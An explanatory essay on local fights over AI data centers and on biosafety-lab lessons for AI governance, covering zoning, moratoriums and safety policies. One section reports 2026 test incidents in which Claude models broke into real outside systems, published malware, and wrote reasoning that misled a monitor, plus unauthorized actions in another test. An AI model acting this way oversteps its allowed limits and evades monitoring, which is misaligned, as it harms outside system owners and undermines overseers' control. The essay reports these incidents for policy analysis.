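In theory, distant people could pay the host to refuse the laboratory. Project A costs them 194 and gives the host 94, so both sides would be better off if distant people paid the host 150 to turn it down. But most distant people have never heard of the laboratory, nobody could collect a few cents from each of them, and everyone would prefer to let others pay. Other towns might also volunteer to host the laboratory just to be paid to refuse it.

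Under the first guideline of the Facility Siting Credo, as Laws and Susskind give it, developers should involve every group that the choice of site might affect, so the host's agreement alone is not enough. The groups affected by a landfill mostly live in the same region, but a laboratory with pandemic influenza could affect people everywhere.

Under a 1987 Maine law, a storage site for low-level radioactive waste needed approval from 60 percent of voters in the host community and a majority in the state legislature. The host could refuse the waste, but it could not accept it on behalf of the whole state. A similar test for a laboratory could let the host refuse the building, while a body representing a much larger population decided whether the research was worth the risk. Congress could represent the rest of the United States, but for most pathogens, no international body has the power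 to do the same for people in other countries.

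## What do local decisions about AI data centers control?

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. AI companies use the largest ones to train models and to run them. During training, thousands of chips process huge amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months to produce a file of numbers called weights. To run the model, computers load a copy of that file and answer users' requests over the internet. A company can train a model in one state, copy the weights to data centers in several others and serve customers almost anywhere.

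Many American towns have tried to keep AI data centers out, often successfully. Local officials have a lot of power over whether a data center is built on a particular piece of land, but almost none over what AI companies do with the computers inside.

### Who can approve or block a data center

City and county governments usually decide first, because their zoning rules determine how owners may use their land. Where the rules allow data centers "by right," officials only check that the plans meet technical standards, and there may be no hearing or vote. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, allowed many of them this way until March 2025. Elsewhere a developer may need a special permit or a zoning change, which a council or planning board can refuse. A city with its own water utility may also be able to refuse service to a site outside its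 borders.

State utility regulators rule on electricity rates and sometimes on contracts with very large customers, and state environmental agencies issue permits for backup generators. State legislatures grant or withhold tax breaks and can usually overrule local governments. Federal agencies matter less unless a project needs federal land, money or permits. They must then do environmental reviews, which have become narrower.

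Relae, which tracks these disputes, counted 16 data center projects that community opposition stopped between July and September 2026, as reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments formally denied seven and blocked four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

Some governments have adopted moratoriums, or temporary bans, before receiving a proposal. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI firm 10a Labs, lists several in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months while officials wrote rules. Independence County, Arkansas, citing its limited water supply, stopped data centers through 2031. New York began the first statewide moratorium, a year-long halt on new "hyperscale" (very large) centers. The governor of Texas paused new connections to the power grid and ordered an audit.

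### How many projects opponents have stopped

The published totals differ because researchers count different things. Data Center Watch counts both projects that opponents blocked and those they only delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found at least 75 such projects in the first three months of 2026, representing almost as much planned investment as in all of 2025. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives the 2025 total, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition.

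| Period | Counted by | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
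| July–September 2026 | Heatmap News | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| January–September 2026 | Heatmap News | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap News's estimate for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Heatmap News thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. It also found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually canceled, a much better record for opponents than the South End residents had in court.

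The dollar value of canceled projects can overstate how much of the data center boom opponents stopped. Those projects were worth about a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centers and AI in 2026. But spending on a canceled project might have been spread over many years. The developer might also build the same thing in another county, and none of the counts subtracts projects that moved.

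### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 41 local contests decided questions about data centers, and in 40 of them they favored limits, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them:

- five complete bans and 12 partial ones, some of which covered only large data centers
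- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine
- two measures that applied zoning to areas in Adams County, Ohio
- two requirements for voters to approve certain projects
- two advisory statements of opposition in Illinois
- one requirement, in Perry, Ohio, for developers that want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees

Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Four were proposals to rezone residential land in Wilmington, Ohio, and seven were advisory. The only result that favored data centers was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

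These results are strong evidence of how people vote once a data center becomes a local issue, but weaker evidence about the whole country. Of the 41 contests, 21 were in Ohio, and a question usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organized. A survey reported in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* suggests that opposition is also common elsewhere, though the survey's margin was much smaller than in these votes.

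### What opponents object to

Most recorded objections to data centers are about the building. Data Center Watch's first survey of these disputes, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that local concerns were the main motive. The common ones were utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space.

Electricity bills have since become perhaps the most prominent complaint. A utility may have to build power plants and transmission lines for a data center, and households may pay part of the cost, depending on how regulators set rates. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), said of the cost of such improvements, "It doesn't go to the developer." *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Duke Energy expects data centers and other large users to account for more than 80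 percent of its new demand in North Carolina.

Water use and noise depend more on the design and the site. Many data centers use a lot of water because they cool their computers by evaporating it, and fans and generators can disturb neighbors. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the November results to anger over pollution as well as bills, and to years of campaigning by Black environmental organizers.

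People also object to how officials make data center deals. Some developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn late or never which company wants the site and what tax breaks it would get. Data Center Watch reports that some states have restricted these agreements.

Some people object to AI itself. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns, along with electricity costs and local control. But that concern could reflect worry about jobs, dislike of technology companies or opposition to so much construction. Nobody appears to have counted how often people at local hearings raise catastrophic or worldwide harm, such as AI systems escaping human control. The ballot measures suggest that such harm rarely shapes the rules. In Grove City, Ohio,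 for example, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of electricity (roughly what 16,000 homes use on average) or 500,000 gallons of water a day. These limits would apply equally to two data centers of the same size, even if only one trained a dangerous model.

### May a town consider the dangers of AI?

What a local decision controls depends on the kind of decision. A board ruling on a permit generally has to apply the standards in its own ordinance, such as traffic, noise and compatibility with nearby buildings, and base its ruling on evidence from the hearing. A board that refused a permit because AI might cause a catastrophe would probably lose in court, because that danger doesn't depend on the site and few ordinances have a standard that covers it.

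A council or electorate has much more freedom when it makes a general rule, such as a ban on data centers. Courts usually uphold a zoning law if it has some reasonable connection to public health, safety or welfare, and concerns about electricity and water use would normally be enough. Voters can support a ban because they fear AI, without having to prove that the fear is justified.

Congress can narrow local governments' freedom to refuse a project. Under a 1996 law, they may not refuse a cell tower because of the environmental effects of its radio waves if those waves are within federal limits. Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent for opponents of data centers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but it let California halt new plants because the state gave an economic reason. No court appears to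 have ruled on whether a data center can be refused because of catastrophic AI risk.

Someone who is afraid of AI therefore has a good reason to talk about water at a permit hearing. Hearing records probably understate how many opponents worry about AI, though no one can say by how much.

### Tucson's refusal

A dispute in Arizona shows how much a city can gain by refusing a data center project. In June 2025 the Pima County Board of Supervisors voted 3–2 to sell and rezone 290 acres southeast of Tucson for Project Blue, a group of data centers. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the city's utility could supply the water.

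Local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and residents learned from reporters that the intended user was Amazon. Beale said it would pay for an 18-mile pipeline to bring treated wastewater to the site, but the first buildings would have used drinking water until the pipeline was ready. Crowds filled the city's public meetings in the summer, where people argued mostly about water in a desert, electricity and secrecy.

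On August 6, 2025, the city council voted unanimously against the project. Beale kept the site, which was still under the county's authority, and switched to an air-cooled design that needed far less water. That December, state regulators approved Tucson Electric Power's agreement to supply the electricity.

The council had protected the city's water, and opponents had forced a real change in the design. But air cooling generally takes more electricity, and the city gave up the chance to set other conditions through its own zoning when it refused annexation. The decision never covered what models the computers might train or run.

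A city can have even less influence when the site is across a state line. Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, and in June 2026 the neighboring city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium, according to Data Center Watch. The moratorium could keep similar projects out of Superior, but the city had no power over the one in Hermantown.

### Proposals for a national moratorium

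Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants to use construction limits to control AI itself. On March 25, 2026, he introduced a bill to halt the building of AI data centers nationwide. His office described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

Sanders's reasons are very different from those in most local disputes. The U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, opens with ten warnings about unchecked AI. Only one concerns a data center, a huge site in Louisiana. The other nine concern the effects of AI and robots, including lost jobs, surveillance and human extinction. Sanders cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out."

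The moratorium would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale." It would also cover other sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or racks of computers that use a lot of power. Existing centers could keep running, but their owners could not upgrade them. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, so it's unclear whether a company could replace old chips with new ones, which could greatly increase its computing power without a new building.

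Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met several conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, and the economic gains from AI would have to reach workers. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and "communities that would be affected" would have the power to approve or reject them. Sanders presumably means the people who live near the data centers, although the bill describes dangers from AI that could affect everyone.

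The approval requirement is the part that deals most directly with catastrophic harm, but it applies to products before their release, so a company could apparently train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval.

To discourage companies from building abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI to any country without comparable laws. This would make the moratorium considerably harder to evade, but companies could still use chips already abroad or chips that American export rules don't cover.

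#### Support and criticism

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on June 24, 2026, with nine cosponsors. She refers to the "existential harm AI poses to our society," but her examples are surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, backed a national moratorium the same day (Siegel, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, 2026).

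In November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a moratorium on data center construction. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guarantees taxpayers "no rate increases," according to a Washington Examiner article on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Hawley has also pressed for tighter control of AI, but his moratorium could end without any new rule about AI models. Sanders also wants to stop construction but disagrees with Hawley about the conditions for resuming it.

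Congress could meet Hawley's condition without meeting most of Sanders's. On November 9 the Senate voted 73–25 to begin debate on a broad infrastructure bill that would make data center developers pay for the power and grid improvements they need. If that provision became law and worked, it would remove one of the most popular reasons for a moratorium, and AI development could continue as before.

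The economist Matt Hasan prefers that approach. He told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem, but that a nationwide halt would be "a blunt and economically costly response" (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium*, 2026). This is a good objection if the problem is electricity bills, because charging developers is a much more precise remedy. It doesn't address Sanders's goal of slowing AI down, because a developer that pays for its own power plant can still train any AI model it likes.

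President Trump has been much harsher about local opponents, saying they "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). Opponents of a pause also commonly argue that it would give China the lead. This objection has some force because the export ban would limit what China could buy from the United States but would not stop Chinese companies from building data centers with their own chips. Its strength depends on how much American restrictions would slow those companies and whether other governments would adopt similar laws.

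#### Where the bills stand

Neither chamber appears to have voted on the moratorium by early December 2026. At publication, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the proposal unlikely to advance. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), shows no Senate action after the bill went to committee in March. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a moratorium was "not on the table" in the House energy committee in July.

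The midterm elections improved the chances of the bill for a national moratorium on data centers. On November 17, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass it (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to reintroduce theirs. It would then need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and his administration has promoted data centers.

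### What a local refusal leaves untouched

If Grove City's voters reject a data center, residents can still use the same AI models on computers elsewhere, with little or no noticeable delay. A criminal outside the town could also use one of those models to attack its hospital.

A developer may easily find another site, because it needs only one willing town, while its opponents need every town to refuse. Suppose a company has five candidate sites, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The developer's real odds are probably worse, because towns learn from one another's campaigns and a state can close many sites at once, but it still has a large advantage.

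Refusals can matter more together than individually. AI companies want many large sites, each with a good supply of power, and every cancellation delays them. *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article about the real estate firm, reports that only 1.4 percent of data center space in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, and that local approval had become a constraint on building, as power already was. With so little spare space, widespread refusals could make computing more expensive and delay some AI projects.

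Even so, construction reached a record in the same period, and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest market. A shortage of computing power also might not slow the most dangerous work first, because each company chooses what to give up and might cut a free chatbot before the training of its next model.

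## Which lessons from the laboratories hold for AI?

AI developers have already borrowed the idea of biosafety levels from the laboratories. In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published a plan for preventing large-scale devastation by AI. Such devastation could result from people misusing a model, for example to make a biological weapon, or from a model acting against its designers' intentions. Anthropic based the plan on "AI Safety Levels," which it "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels. More dangerous models would require stricter precautions.

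### What remains of the AI Safety Levels

Biosafety levels guide precautions fairly well because scientists usually know a pathogen's basic properties before they handle it. But a developer has to test a new AI model to learn what it can do, and the tests can miss things. By early 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and said the judgment had become "more subjective than we would like."

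Anthropic rewrote the plan that February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, keeps the levels only as names for protections already in use. "ASL-3," for example, covers measures against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, such as software that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic no longer lists the controls future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It wants developers to make a strong argument that their models won't cause a catastrophe.

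Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy instead separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

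Davis, California, faced much the same problem, since its opposition to a laboratory could move the danger elsewhere. Anthropic's argument is serious, but any company in a race can use it, and outsiders can't easily check whether its rivals would be worse. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research center on AI governance, concluded that honesty about these constraints was better than retaining commitments the company wouldn't follow.

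Anthropic can still choose to wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's behavior. But Anthropic wrote its own safety levels and revised the policy that contains them eight times in less than three years, whereas federal health agencies wrote the biosafety manual for laboratories.

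### The 2026 test incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test computers online. In the most serious case, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Another case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

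In these incidents, as in the tularemia infections at Boston University, people chose precautions for the hazard they thought they had. The Boston researchers took light precautions because they believed their strain was harmless. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards it puts on released models, as is standard for such tests, and relied on the tests being isolated, which they were not.

The incidents also show how one mistake can defeat two barriers, the problem the National Research Council found in the Kansas risk assessment. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the break-ins. One system, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst case. The model's reasoning claimed that the internet around it was simulated, which led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion. Anthropic found that other monitors, which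 block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behavior.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation can't be the whole answer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

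The four incidents were failures of containment and of the models' behavior, but they were far from a global catastrophe. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked together or tried to hide what they did.

### Control the activity as well as the site

Boston's permits for the laboratory building could not determine which viruses scientists would later make inside it. Similarly, a company can switch a data center from running a harmless program to training a dangerous model without changing anything a zoning board can see. Rules about what people do inside the building are therefore at least as necessary for AI as for laboratories.

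*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested two ways to slow AI down. Governments could limit the computing power used for AI research, or block the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards are ready. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. The laboratory disputes support that preference, because a cap on the number of BSL-4 rooms would not restrict a risky influenza experiment at BSL-3.

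An activity rule also has to cover testing before a model is released. The four incidents happened during Anthropic's pre-release tests, so a license required only for release would have come too late. University biosafety committees review an experiment before it begins, and AI tests may need similar approval, including a check that the test computers really are offline. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking, but these are the company's own rules.

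### Have independent experts review the risk study first

In Kansas, DHS was responsible for its own risk studies, and it took outside reviewers to show how weak they were. AI developers also write their own risk studies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models is "very unlikely." Misalignment means that a model's goals or behavior differ from what its developers intended. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but this does not replace an independent review.

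Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and one other official approve each risk report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and then has 30 days to comment, so the public could wait up to 37 days after the board receives it. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board considers a report, but doesn't yet require this.

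Anthropic's changing account of the test incidents is a good reason to involve outsiders sooner. In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had dismissed evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but for weeks the public had only its first interpretation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has since agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and records.

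More outside review may be coming. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other groups in a letter urging the Senate to make independent audits mandatory (ARI, 2026).

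To apply this lesson to AI, reviewers would also have to examine the model during and after training. Reviewers could study the Kansas site, its cattle and its building plans before construction, but nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Before training, reviewers could check the security against theft, the isolation of test computers and the conditions for stopping. Even examining the model later might not be enough, since Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in the incidents.

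Review also needs someone with the power to refuse. The National Research Council called the Kansas assessment inadequate, and DHS built the laboratory anyway.

### Do not let a danger label hide what can spread

The BSL-4 ban that Boston rejected in 2014 would have stopped work on Ebola and allowed work on 1918 influenza. A single scale of danger for AI could also misjudge how far harm could spread. A very capable model on well-guarded computers may threaten fewer people than a weaker one whose weights anyone can download. Electricity use, which some data center rules rely on, is an even worse measure of that spread.

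Anthropic had noticed part of this problem by March 2025, when it wrote that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." Its current policy treats weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research as separate dangers. This is better than a single scale, but people can still read more protection into a label than it provides. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model.

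That may have been right for the models of the time. But the sealed study of the Boston laboratory had ranked insiders as a greater threat than outsiders, and one stolen copy of a model could reach as many people as any release. The 2026 policy recommends protection even against malicious employees with the highest access, though only once models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

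Legal definitions can have similar gaps. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI both define a catastrophic risk as one of death, serious injury or property damage from a "single incident," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Thousands of small attacks using copies of one model might not qualify, even if together they did more damage than one large attack. Both states also generally require actual harm before an incident is reportable, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. The 2026 break-ins might not have been reportable, since Anthropic described no injuries and found no concealment.

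### Do not treat a willing host as everyone's consent

The lesson that a host town can't consent to risks on behalf of people elsewhere applies to AI almost unchanged. A town that welcomes a data center can accept the noise and the demand for power and water for itself, but it can't accept a cyberattack for a company in another country. The owners of the systems that Claude entered hadn't agreed to anything, and it made no difference to them whether the town hosting the computers had voted for the building.

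AI companies can defend the risks they impose on people abroad better than some laboratories can. People abroad can often use a new model on the day of its release, but might wait years for a vaccine. Hansson's standard is that a risk is acceptable as part of a fair system that benefits the people exposed. A widely available model meets that standard better than an experiment that makes influenza more contagious. This defense doesn't cover people who never use the model, and it's weakest for unreleased models, including some of those in the 2026 incidents, because these can harm outsiders before offering them any benefit.

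### How different are the hazards?

The table separates documented differences from those that are reasonable inferences.

| | Laboratories | AI models | Basis for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | A contagious pathogen needs new hosts | Anyone with the weights can copy them exactly | Inference |
| Ordinary use | Staff try to keep pathogens inside | Companies offer access almost worldwide | Common practice |
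| Recovery | Isolation, vaccines or culling can end some outbreaks | A company can shut down its own service but can't recall stolen copies | Inference |
| Relocation | The work needs another specially built laboratory | A finished model moves easily; training is harder to move | Inference |
| Accident record | Decades of reports, with large gaps | A few recent cases, mostly from companies | Anthropic and Johnson |

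The most important difference between pathogens and AI models is how they are copied. If a model's weights took up one terabyte (an invented figure), a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. Suppose the thief then made 100 copies, and investigators had a 99 percent chance of finding and deleting each one. If those chances were independent, investigators would have about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of deleting them all. An outbreak can die out by luck when each patient infects few others, but a file can sit on a disk for years. But a stored model does nothing until someone runs it, and running a large one takes expensive computers.

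Numerical risk estimates are even less reliable for AI than they were for the Boston and Kansas laboratories, because AI lacks an accident record. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought the models could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents involving six test runs, or about one run in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident, it searched 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious, which brings the total to seven runs, or one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added records came from work with little or no chance of such a break-in. Neither rate is a good estimate of the danger in ordinary use or of the chance of a catastrophe.

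A duty to report AI incidents, like American laboratories' duty to report releases of listed pathogens, would be a simple way to start building a record. It should cover near misses and incidents involving unreleased models.

### Why location still matters

Governments should probably regulate the buildings where models are trained as well as the models. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of power, so there are presumably few suitable sites, and each takes a long time to build. Officials can find such a site, inspect it and, if necessary, shut off its power, none of which they can do to a copied model file.

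Advanced AI training currently takes place at relatively few sites, so it looks more like smallpox research, which is confined to two laboratories, than influenza research. But there are more than two large AI sites, and companies may be able to divide training among several smaller ones. Better methods could also reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. Physical control will probably work best before and during training, and lose much of its value once the model's weights have been copied elsewhere.

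This form of control belongs mainly to national governments, because a town can close one site, but only a government with authority over many sites can stop a company from moving the work. Even a national halt in the United States could put Chinese companies in the lead if it lasted long and China did not cooperate. Amodei wrote that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

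### Who could speak for distant people?

#### States

California has under half a percent of the world's people, but several leading AI companies are based there, so a safeguard that one of them adopts to comply with state law could protect users everywhere. According to GovAI, the California and New York laws and the European Union's AI Act build on safety frameworks that Anthropic, and then 11 other companies, had already adopted.

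*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, describes the federal government's opposition to state regulation of advanced AI. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought that overriding the states made it harmful on balance. The worry was reasonable because a weak national law can remove the protection that a strong state law gives people far outside the state.

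#### Congress

The newer federal AI bills would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
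| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, also covering models used only inside the company |

The SAFE AI Act fits the lessons from the laboratories best. Evaluators who don't work for the developer would test models before companies used them internally. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or restrict the "inputs" to development. Computing power is an obvious input, so officials could control AI development through the sites that house the computers.

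The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Compensation is a poor remedy for a pandemic, but it suits break-ins like those of 2026, where both the victim and the developer were known. It would help little after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer.

Hashim and colleagues mainly object that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. None of the three bills is law, and the current Congress ends in January. All three would leave the final decision to American officials, who don't answer to people abroad.

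#### International bodies

Foreign governments can protect their citizens in part by setting conditions for companies that want to sell in their markets, as the European Union does. Those conditions wouldn't stop an escaped model or a criminal with a stolen one. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge developers' safety arguments and that countries coordinate their standards, so that companies don't benefit from the weakest rules.

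Lifland (2026), who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. That timeline is disputed, but if it is right, his conclusion is hard to avoid. CSIS found that international meetings on AI had turned away from safety toward investment and national control. No international body can currently refuse a dangerous model on behalf of the people it might harm.

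### Is local action worth the effort?

Unlike most people exposed to AI, local opponents of data centers have a real chance to stop part of it. Many refusals together can make computing power scarcer, and they get politicians' attention. Johnson describes the November 2026 elections as shaped in part by a backlash against AI and data centers, and reports that the leader of the House Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. The summer's break-ins probably also helped, so it's impossible to say how much credit local campaigns deserve. But the South End residents never had such national influence.

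The argument against local action is that it mostly puts pressure on the site rather than on how the model is developed. A developer can settle complaints about water and electricity and then train the same model with its neighbors' approval. Refusals may also send projects to places with weaker oversight. If opposition to very large sites led companies to divide training among many smaller ones, national inspectors could find it harder to monitor. As Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the risk depends heavily on how developers build and test their models, and a zoning board has almost no influence over that.

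The argument against local action is stronger if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe through zoning alone. Local action makes more sense as a way to win protection for neighbors and to press Congress for rules on the AI models themselves. A campaign that ends once the developer agrees to pay for electricity will have won only protection for neighbors.

Towns could also try to bargain for information, as opponents of the laboratory in Hamilton, Montana, did when they obtained a list of its pathogens for local doctors. A town might ask whether a company plans to train advanced models at the site, who audits those models and whether the company will report serious incidents publicly. Courts might not let a town require these disclosures in a zoning permit, but a developer that wants tax breaks or city water could agree to them.
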